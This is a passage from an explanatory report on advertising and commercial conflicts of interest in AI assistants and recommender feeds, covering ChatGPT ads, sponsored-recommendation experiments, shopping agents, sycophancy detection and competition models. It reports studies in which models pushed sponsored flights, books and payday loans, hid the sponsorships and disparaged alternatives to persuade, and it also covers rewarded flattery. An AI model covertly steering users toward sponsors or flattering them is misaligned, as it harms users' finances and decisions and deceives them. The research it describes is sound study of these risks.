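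Chai aimed for longer conversations from the start, so it might have rewarded the same things even with a perfect record of users' considered judgements. Meta's case is less clear, because Han and colleagues wanted to measure satisfaction but settled for a measure that predicted retention.

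## Whose interest does an assistant serve when it carries advertising?

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October it was selling them in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company now has to satisfy both customers who want good answers and businesses that pay to influence what those customers buy.

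### How adverts in ChatGPT work

ChatGPT shows adverts only to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. More expensive plans have no adverts, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Each advert sits below an answer and carries a label. The system chooses an advert using the current conversation, the advert and its landing page, and the advertiser's hints about which conversations would suit it. If personalisation is on, it can also use the user's past chats. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auctions for the advertising space.

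OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" without giving a formula. In the textbook version, advertiser $i$ bids $b_i$ per click, the system gives the advert a relevance score $q_i$, and the highest $b_iq_i$ wins. If advertiser 1 wins and advertiser 2 comes second, the winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead:

$$\text{price}=\frac{b_2q_2}{q_1}$$

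Suppose a user asks an assistant for quick dinner ideas. A meal-kit company bids $5 and has a relevance score of 0.04, while a grocery delivery service bids $3 and has a score of 0.08. The delivery service wins because its bid multiplied by its relevance score is 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the meal-kit company. It pays 0.20/0.08 = $2.50 per click.

Weighting by relevance spares users some useless adverts, and OpenAI says it aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. But if relevance mostly means the chance of a click, then $b_iq_i$ is the most the operator can expect to earn from showing the advert, and a click counts as a success even if the user goes on to buy something disappointing.

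OpenAI promises that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT will recommend the same headphones whether or not a headphone maker has paid for the space below the answer, unlike a shop that ranks products by commission. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never see conversations. Advertising still gives OpenAI a reason to want more conversations, especially about shopping, because each one is another place to put an advert.

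### What outsiders have measured

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss who sees adverts on ChatGPT. They and Ro Encarnación had run 91 simulated accounts, designed to look like people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts received 3,602 adverts in more than 127,000 conversations, or about three per hundred, and the adverts were clearly separate from the answers.

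Simulated accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more adverts. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, or about 18% for every $10,000. The researchers don't know why. Advertisers might bid more for some audiences, or the accounts' conversations might have differed, so the result isn't evidence that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. The gap may be wider among real users, because better-off people can more easily pay for a plan without adverts.

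Adverts are much more common when people ask about things to buy. Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools, found adverts in ChatGPT on 26% of more than 50,000 commercial prompts. About one advert in seven was unrelated to the prompt. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that in 96% of cases the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source.

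That last figure is consistent with OpenAI's promise, since an advertiser that had paid to influence the answer would presumably appear in it more often. But it is weak evidence, because an answer could favour a company without citing it, and an advertiser that does appear may simply be a good source. A stronger test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions many times before and after a company starts advertising, then count how often the answers recommend it.

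In February, OpenAI said that adverts could not appear near health, mental health or politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company allowed some health and finance adverts and had changed its rules on sensitive topics four times since March. SE Ranking found adverts on 29% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with under 3% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

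The formats are changing too. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an advert starts a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual adverts, which can appear while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which puts advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, says the company will look for "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. None of this breaks the promise about answers, but a user who has spent ten minutes getting advice from ChatGPT may be less suspicious of a sponsored agent in the same app than they would be of a salesman.

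OpenAI reported in March that the adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This suggests that the adverts annoyed few people, but it is weak evidence of whether people bought the right things, because someone who doesn't notice bad advice has no reason to lose trust.

### What rival companies promise

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compiled companies' official positions as of May 2026. Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of adverts, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users haven't asked for. The paper also reports that Microsoft sells adverts and separates them from its assistant's answers, and that Google sells them in its AI search products. Google said in January that it had no current plans for adverts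 in its Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026).

Operators can change promises like these. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, note that major companies are trying out sponsored content after earlier descriptions of advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". An operator without adverts still wants people to renew their subscriptions, so it has some of the same reasons to flatter them.

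### Beside the answer, inside it or behind it

Suppose someone asks an assistant for good headphones under $100. An operator could leave the answer unchanged and put a labelled advert underneath, as OpenAI says it does. It could insert a paragraph about a sponsor's headphones into the answer, with or without a label. Or it could instruct the model to favour the sponsor without specifying the wording, which may skew the comparison itself and leave no separate advert to label.

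An advert inside an answer can be less disruptive because it is harder to spot. *LLMAdBench* (2026) therefore has people compare versions of an answer on several separate questions, including which reads more smoothly, which advert is easier to notice, which they would be more likely to click and which feels less manipulative. An operator that A/B tested only clicks would learn the answer to just one of these questions.

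Most experiments so far test what models do when an operator instructs them to promote products. This is worth knowing before any operator does so, but the results are not evidence that OpenAI or any other company gives such instructions.

### Twenty-three models and a sponsored flight

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions and is not normally visible to users, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much.

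Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. All four companies have since released newer models, and because results vary this much between models, one model's result is a poor guide to its successor's.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of users who seemed worse off. The extra cost hurts a rich person less, but paying double for a similar flight doesn't help them either. To separate users' interests from the operator's, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth $w$ and the operator's commission rate $r$. If the sponsored flight costs $c_s$ and the other $c_n$, they model the chance of a sponsored recommendation as

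$$P=\sigma\!\left(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The model's starting preference is $\alpha$, its concern for the user's loss is $\beta$, and its interest in the operator's commission is $\gamma$. Most models responded to the user's loss. They responded much less consistently to the commission.

In a replication titled *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. With a 10% commission, it recommended the sponsored flight 10% of the time to a user with $500 and 88% of the time to one with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed these rates by no more than five percentage points. So the model was following a hint to favor the sponsored flight, less often when the user was obviously poor, rather than working out how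 to earn the site the most money. A feed that learns from clicks or sales is different because its training rewards it for every extra dollar. An operator could train an assistant that way too, but these tests don't show how such an assistant would behave.

The models also suggested sponsored flights to users who had asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they mentioned the alternative. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed it, although it was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test. A real booking site might add a label outside the model's text, so its users might still be told about the sponsorship.

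Telling a model to put the customer first didn't reliably help. Many models shifted in the intended direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. An operator with good intentions would still have to test whether its instructions work.

### Payday loans, and three ways to get the wrong number

In another test, Wu and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a general assistant to promote payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest. When the user described being in financial trouble, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored lender 71% of the time. When Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials, and ten open models, which anyone can download, did so in 958 of 1,000.

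Those last figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers counted a reply as a promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would also have counted. They checked 30 replies by hand and concluded that this error was below 2%, but that sample is too small to show this, because even if it contained no errors, the true rate could be as high as 10%. The rate of promotion would still be very high, and this is the test in which following the operator's instruction would hurt users most.

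Maier and colleagues are candid about how easily such tests go wrong. They used a second language model as a judge to classify the replies about flights, and their first attempt had three faults that produced no error message:

| What went wrong | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| The judge used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict | Sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%, when about 65% was expected |
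| Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning, so the software saved an empty reply | Sponsored alternatives seemed rarer than they were |
| The judge could read the model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the instructions | Concealment of sponsorship appeared to be 3%, when about 96% was expected |

Even after they had fixed these faults, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations depended on which model judged the replies. For the same 1,000 replies from the open models, GPT-4o classified 47% as sponsored recommendations, an open model 65% and GPT-4o mini 71%. The rate was well above zero with all three judges, but above half with only two.

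Maier and colleagues' replication matches the original result for GPT-3.5 Turbo less closely than it appears to. They report a starting preference $\alpha$ of 0.81, close to the original 0.86. But the original paper describes its values as base recommendation rates, and they all lie between 0 and 1, so 0.86 seems to be a probability. Converting 0.81 to a probability with $\sigma$ gives 69%. The better evidence is that sponsored recommendations were common in a mostly new set of models, and that all ten open models made them more often to richer users.

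### What asking for a table does

Maier and colleagues also tried adding a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the user | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
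| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request, for a table, worked best. It reduced GPT-4o's rate to zero, while an operator instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced it from 45% to 26%.

Despite the paper's title, it isn't clear that the table accounts for most of the effect. The most successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well without a table. Once the user has said exactly how to choose, the operator has little left to influence. Giving such instructions is easy for two flights that differ mainly in price, but much harder for a pension, a therapist or a laptop, where people ask for advice because they don't know which criteria matter.

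The user also has to suspect a problem before making these requests, which the researchers tried only on flights. They doubt that comparison shopping would help somebody in financial distress, and argue that only a model trained to refuse to promote the loan would protect that person. An operator determined to favour its sponsors could presumably also train a model to resist requests for neutrality.

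### Do people buy what a chatbot promotes?

A recommendation harms a user only if they follow it. Salvi and colleagues tested whether people do, using 2,012 regular e-book readers who chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other groups talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed its suggestions in a row. In the simplest version, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

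| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would give 20%, so putting books first on a search page had almost no effect. The fairest measure of persuasion is the gap between the neutral and persuasive chatbots that both put sponsored books first. That gap was 34 percentage points and didn't differ significantly between the five models.

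The persuasive chatbots rarely lied. They wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about others, tied it to what the reader had said, and attached caveats to the alternatives. Criticizing the other books or barely describing them predicted readers' choices better than praising the sponsored ones did. The chatbots chose these tactics in response to each conversation, so this is only a correlation. If it holds up, checking an assistant's claims about a sponsored product would miss much of the problem, which lies in how it describes the alternatives.

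The labels reduced the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the reported margins of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 12 points. Even with the labels, more than half the readers chose a book they had been warned the chatbot would promote. Readers can't tell from a label beside one book that the lukewarm description of the next is part of the advertising.

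It is less clear whether these readers were worse off. The researchers offered everybody $1 instead of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. After readers learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasive versions and one point in the search version. Readers who used the chatbots were no more confident that their book suited them than those who used search, but they were more satisfied, so an operator that tracked satisfaction would not have noticed a problem.

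The experiment's design limited the harm. The chatbot could suggest only books that had come up in a search for what the reader wanted, and sponsors were assigned at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as the rest. Outside the experiment, sponsors may pay most to promote products with high margins or hidden drawbacks. Persuasion was also easier because the stakes were low and the researchers had asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere. About two-thirds of the readers preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few can have cared much which book they got.

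Other evidence also suggests that people are bad at noticing adverts in a chatbot's answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot with no adverts, with labelled adverts woven into its answers, or with unlabelled ones. They struggled to spot the adverts and rated the answers with unlabelled adverts more highly.

However, hiding a sales pitch can make it less effective for the operator. In the book experiment, telling the chatbot to conceal its persuasion cut the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by 20 percentage points, probably because the chatbot described the alternatives more fully and tailored its pitch less. Each reader used the chatbot only once. Salvi and colleagues note that over repeated conversations, growing trust could make a chatbot more persuasive, or users could become more sceptical.

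### When an agent does the shopping

Some assistants now buy things for users. Even an agent that serves only the user's interests may do badly, because someone else runs the shop. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in simulated shops that use familiar sales techniques, such as sponsored slots, discount badges and prices that rise once the buyer opens the product page. The discounts and product descriptions are accurate, so an agent that read everything carefully could find the best product.

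Without any of these techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting bought the best product every time. Adding sponsored placement alone reduced that to 63% of the time. In another test, the agent never bought an inferior product in 60 attempts, but bought it in 48 of 60 once it appeared in a sponsored slot.

Sponsored placement had a much smaller effect on the readers who searched for books. The tasks aren't equivalent, because the readers chose by taste, while each of the agent's tasks had a best answer. Still, one might expect a program to resist a sponsored slot better than people do, since it doesn't get tired or tempted. *CAVEAT* warns that agents may treat a prominent sign of credibility as evidence that a product meets the user's needs.

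The shop can mislead agents without intending to. Suppose the seller of the inferior product makes $10 on each sale. If a slot raises that seller's sales from 0 to 80 per 100 agents, it is worth $800 to the seller, and the shop can charge nearly that much for it. If the shop runs A/B tests on its page layout and keeps whatever earns the most, it will keep the slot, and the seller will keep paying. The shop and the seller don't have to agree to mislead agents, or even know why the slot works.

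These shops are simulations, so the results measure how easily an agent can be misled, not how often real marketplaces mislead one. An agent's own operator could add a second conflict of interest by taking a commission from certain shops. The user might then see only a receipt, without the rival products or the reasons the agent rejected them.

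## Can users detect the conflict, and does competition protect them?

Users who suspect that a feed or an assistant works against their interests have usually seen only one version of it. They don't see the posts that another ranking would have chosen or the answer that a blunter model would have given. Operators compare versions with A/B tests, but it would take a user a long time to do the same.

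### How long one user would need

Suppose a user is glad of 50% of what one version of a feed recommends and 52% of what another recommends. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a test needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

observations of each version, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. That comes to roughly 10,000. A user who judges 20 recommendations a day would need about 1,000 days to test both versions. An app with a million interactions a day gets as many in half an hour.

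| Share of recommendations the user is glad of | Observations per version | One user, 20 a day | Operator, a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 70% | 90 | 9 days | 16 seconds |
| 50% or 60% | 385 | 38 days | 1 minute |
| 50% or 52% | 9,800 | 2.7 years | 28 minutes |
| 50% or 51% | 39,200 | 10.7 years | 2 hours |

Users take four times as long to detect a change that is half as large. They can therefore notice a drastic change within days, as they did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but they may never notice a small one.

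Even a user patient enough to compare versions of a feed for 1,000 days couldn't trust the result, because users can't assign themselves to versions at random, and both their tastes and the feed will change many times over that period. The operator gets plenty of clicks from a half-hour test, but the test measures only engagement unless the operator also asks people whether they were glad they used the feed.

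### What users notice about flattery

Flattery is easier to spot than a change in ranking, because some of it is visible in the wording. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users had noticed stock praise, such as answers that began by calling an ordinary question excellent.

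Some users ran small tests, in which they proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, pretended to be somebody else, put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or reworded the question and asked again. One user suggested asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning a suspected allergy, so that the question wouldn't reveal which answer the user hoped for.

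Rewording a question is the closest a user can get to an A/B test, because it changes only the wording and not the model. Comparing versions from memory is less reliable. One user remembered ChatGPT's April release as objective and later versions as too agreeable, but OpenAI's most notorious flattering update came out in late April and lasted only days.

Users who noticed flattery told ChatGPT to challenge them, skimmed past the compliments, switched to a rival or stopped discussing personal matters with it. Others valued the validation, including some who were dealing with trauma or isolation. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about agreeable answers and about 9% expressed serious concern.

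People who post about flattery have already noticed it, so the forum can't show how many others haven't. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of participants' written reflections on the sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the other chatbot. The difference was not significant. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said in an article from Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

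Novices have particular trouble detecting sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems using chatbots with different levels of sycophancy, and mostly attributed any differences between the chatbots to the task or to their own prompts. One participant rated a chatbot unreliable because it had diagnosed a fault the participant didn't believe was there. The study presents this as a case of trusting the chatbot too little.

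### What outsiders can find out

Researchers can get enough observations by pooling data from many users. A thousand users with 20 interactions each per day produce 20,000 observations daily, although a test would need rather more than that because one person's reactions tend to be similar.

Test accounts give researchers the most control. In the audit of ChatGPT's adverts, the researchers designed the 91 simulated accounts themselves, so they knew how the accounts differed. But because a simulated account has no interests of its own, researchers can use it to learn who gets an advert, but not whether the advert is useful to that person. Simulated accounts can also represent only the kinds of user that their designers thought of.

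Donated data comes from real users, who send in screenshots, export their history or install software that records what they see. Volunteers may not be typical users, and their records are often incomplete. The Instacart investigation could use files from only 193 of its 437 participants.

A record of people's choices may also fail to show whether a system served them well. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for users who misjudge results in a fixed way. Suppose an assistant gives good answers 40% of the time, and a user recognises all of these but also mistakes half the bad answers for good ones. The assistant then seems good 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). If the same bias affects how the user sees every alternative, their choices follow the same pattern as those of a user who judges accurately and has better assistants. Nobody can distinguish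 the two users by their choices alone, so an auditor would have to check the answers.

Browser extensions that re-rank feeds, like the one used in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, let outside researchers run experiments in which they randomly assign rankings to users. But that extension didn't cover phone use, and researchers can't use such tools to find out what a platform would have shown if its own system had been optimized for a different objective from the start.

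In the European Union, vetted researchers also have a legal right to some internal data for studying "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or to children. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, they can request it from designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and requests can cover the results of A/B tests. This could close much of the gap between what operators and outsiders know. However, researchers have to know what to ask for, platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and a company that has measured only engagement has no welfare data to share.

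Operators can keep a small random group of users on an old version for months or years. This long-term control group can reveal slow harm that a two-week test would miss, such as users gradually abandoning a feed that is hard to stop scrolling. But only the operator can run this test, and it chooses what to measure and whether to publish the results. The comparison also misses changes that affect both groups, such as creators making angrier videos because the new ranking rewards them.

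All these methods are weakest when the harm falls on a few people, as with the chatbot that learned to give bad advice to only 2% of its simulated users. Suppose a new version raises the share of unhelpful answers from 50% to 70% for 2% of users and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The overall share rises by only 0.4 percentage points, and a test comparing averages would need about 245,000 observations per version to detect it. If the researchers knew which users were affected, 90 per version would be enough. A random sample of 91 people has about a one-in-six chance of including none of the affected users.

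*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes an automatic detector that could warn users about harmful flattery by checking each answer as it arrives, without depending on averages. But it works much less well on models that weren't in its training data. Since operators release new models every few months, it would need frequent retraining.

### Staying on a platform one would rather not have

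Some users act on suspicion alone and change how they click. A person might skip a celebrity story they would enjoy because they fear the feed will then show nothing else. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) cites a laboratory experiment in which over half the participants consciously adapted their behaviour in this way.

In Cen and colleagues' model, users who choose their clicks to influence future recommendations can help a platform at first, because those clicks hint at what they want in the long run. But data collected under one algorithm then becomes a poor guide to how people would behave under another. Users click more honestly when they trust the operator, which gives it some reason to deserve that trust. This incentive is weak if users guess wrongly about what the system tracks.

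Leaving should be a stronger threat, but on a social network each person's decision to leave depends on what everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured this among American college students in the summer of 2023. The researchers asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

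The researchers then described a larger study in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate their accounts together, and asked them whether they would want to be paid for this or would pay to make it happen. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6. The share willing to pay something was 60% among TikTok users and 46% among Instagram users.

Taken at face value, these averages imply the following values per student, compared with a month when none of the students use the platform.

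| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone else uses it and the student doesn't | −$79 | −$53 |

Each student does better by staying than by leaving alone, but the average student would do better still if everyone left. This can happen even if students have no trouble with self-control. Users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

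The choices could have had real consequences, because the researchers said they would run the larger study at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students. In the Instagram survey, participants put the chance of this at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. In a parallel experiment on map apps, people wanted money to give them up even when everyone else would too, so the result for social media doesn't just reflect how the researchers asked the question.

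The dollar figures are less certain for students in general, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and most of the sample was female. People who refused probably valued the platforms more, but 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

A better rival can't easily get people out of this situation, because it must also persuade their friends to switch. Bursztyn and colleagues add that a company can profit from making life worse for people who don't use its product. They suggest that Apple may benefit this way from the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone.

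A person can switch from ChatGPT to Claude without their friends having to switch too, so competition has a better chance of protecting users of assistants than users of social platforms, provided that it rewards what benefits users.

### When competition discourages exploration

Suppose two video apps each show content worth 0.60 to a user, and an untested format would be worth 0.90. One app starts testing new formats, which temporarily lowers the average value of its recommendations to 0.59. If every user picks the app with the higher average, the app running the tests loses all its users. It then has no data to learn from and never discovers the better format. The other app has no reason to look for the better format because it already has every user.

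*Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) presents a theoretical model of the extreme case of this problem, in which users always choose the company with even slightly better expected results. Each company's best strategy is then a "greedy" algorithm that never deliberately explores, so users get poor service because no company looks for anything better. The paper calls this a "death spiral".

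Slightly weaker competition helps users. If 10% of users chose between two apps at random, the app that explores would get half of them, discover the better format and then win over everyone who compares the two. Aridor and colleagues also find in simulations that users do better when one company enters the market first, because it can explore without losing users to a rival. But its head start in data makes it harder for later entrants to catch up.

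Each user in that model visits only once, so they never benefit from the exploration they put up with. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) instead models one user who returns and can switch platforms at any moment. In its example, each platform can recommend mainstream content, which the user likes 70% of the time, or niche content, which they like 80% of the time if it matches their taste and 20% if it doesn't.

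A platform that is 70% sure of the user's taste has a 62% chance of pleasing them with niche content (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A short-sighted algorithm would therefore recommend mainstream content, but a forward-looking one might choose niche content to learn from the user's reaction. The paper's formulas measure impatience with a discount rate. The table shows how sure a platform has to be before it recommends niche content if the platform's rate is 1 and the user's is 10.

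| Algorithm | Confidence required |
|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 83% |
| Forward-looking, no competitor | 64% |
| Forward-looking, with a competitor | 78% |

The monopolist experiments more than this impatient user would like, because the user has nowhere else to go. If there were a competitor, a platform that experimented at 70% confidence would lose the user to the other platform's mainstream content. Competition therefore forces both platforms to experiment exactly as much as the user would choose. Cao and colleagues prove that a forward-looking algorithm always benefits the user under competition, but that under monopoly it can leave a sufficiently impatient user worse off than a short-sighted algorithm would. However, when users are impatient, competing platforms gain less from a forward-looking algorithm than a monopolist does, so they may not pay to develop it.

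This is good for users only if the model's other assumptions hold: switching is free, users can see what both platforms are recommending, and a platform earns money exactly when the user likes an item. Under these assumptions, the operator and user can disagree only about how long to wait for better recommendations. On a real feed, users may switch platforms on impulse. Competition would then make platforms serve that impatience, even though users might have been better off with a platform that planned for the longer term.

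### Several assistants with different biases

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that competition can protect a user even if no operator fully shares the user's interests. In its example, a doctor consults assistants from several drug companies, each of which cares about patients but also wants to sell its own drug.

Suppose three drugs are worth 10, 8 and 5 to a patient, and each company adds 6 to the value of its own. The maker of the worst drug values them at 10, 8 and 11, so it would like the doctor to prescribe that one. But the three companies' valuations average 12, 10 and 7, which is the patient's value plus 2 in each case. The biases cancel out. More generally, the result requires that some weighted combination of the companies' interests comes close to the user's:

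$$u(a,y)\approx\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c,\qquad w_i\ge0$$

Here $u$ is the user's utility from action $a$ when the facts are $y$, $U_i$ is company $i$'s utility, $w_i$ is its weight and $c$ is a constant.

In one version, the doctor tries every assistant and then signs a contract for the most useful one. If all the assistants gave poor advice, better advice would raise the weighted sum, so at least one company would also gain from it. That company could offer an honest assistant and win the contract. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the doctor does about as well as a perfectly aligned assistant would allow.

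This works only if the biases differ. If every operator profits when users talk for longer, any weighted average of their interests still favours long conversations, however many companies enter the market. Collina and colleagues tested the condition on film ratings, moral judgements and opinion polls, and found that combinations of models matched a target much better than any single model did. The result is encouraging for models' opinions, but it doesn't show that their owners' commercial interests cancel out.

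With many users, this protection can also depend on whether companies can tailor their assistants to each person. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for every user if they can. If each company must offer everyone the same assistant, there can be an equilibrium in which no assistant reveals anything useful, because information that helps one user might lead another to do something the company dislikes. Personalisation protects users here because each user can recognise the best assistant. It had the opposite effect on the simulated users who rewarded a chatbot for harmful encouragement.

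Software could do some of the judging for the user. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues model agents that compare recommendations from platforms that can exaggerate. A platform might claim a value of 0.8 for an item worth 0.6 to the user. If agents take these claims at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum of 1, so the agent does no better than choosing at random.

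The agent can protect its user by recording how far each platform's past claims exceeded what the user got, and subtracting that amount from new claims. This requires only that each platform exaggerate fairly consistently. But the agent learns about a platform only when the user consumes something from it, so the number of interactions needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose access to more platforms would be worth an extra 0.05 per interaction if all claims were accurate. If exaggeration is perfectly consistent and the agent learns as fast as is possible in the model, 320 interactions are enough to guarantee that the average user is no worse off with 16 platforms than with the original one, and 640 are enough with 32 platforms.

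In simulations where platforms learned how much to exaggerate, users with such agents eventually gained 0.048 on average compared with staying on their original platform, but about a third were worse off. In simulated markets built from Amazon products, the average result was between a loss of 0.016 and a gain of 0.0004, so it is unclear whether users benefited. In all these simulations, the agent learned each item's exact value as soon as the user consumed it, which isn't possible for a product such as a pension.

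### Do people prefer the better assistant?

The guarantees for assistants depend on users choosing the one that serves them best. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a November study of everyday tasks, casts doubt on whether they do. Participants used an ordinary assistant, an objective one or one of two sycophantic ones. On a benchmark of contested opinions, the ordinary assistant agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, the objective one 55% and the more sycophantic of the other two 90%.

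The objective assistant was more accurate when users pushed back, but people rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Their ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic assistants didn't differ significantly. An operator competing for these ratings would have a reason to drop the objective assistant and no reason to avoid flattery. OpenAI responded to competitive pressure by aiming for more daily users.

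If competition strongly rewarded flattery, newer models would probably flatter more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreement and flattery in different models' first replies to 60 messages and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Either the commercial pressure is weaker than the ratings suggest, or public criticism and operators' own tests have so far counteracted it.

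## Which design changes serve users better?

Designers can change what a system maximises, how it experiments on people, what users can adjust and whose software makes the final choice. Some of these changes help the operator better understand what users want, while others matter even if the operator doesn't want to know.

### Asking people what they wanted

Facebook asks some people who have just watched a Reel, a short video, to rate from 1 to 5 how well it matched their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a small model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would have answered, and the feed moves videos up or down based on its predictions. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb classed a video as matching a viewer's interests, they were right 48% of the time, while the new model is right 63% of the time. In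 an A/B test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

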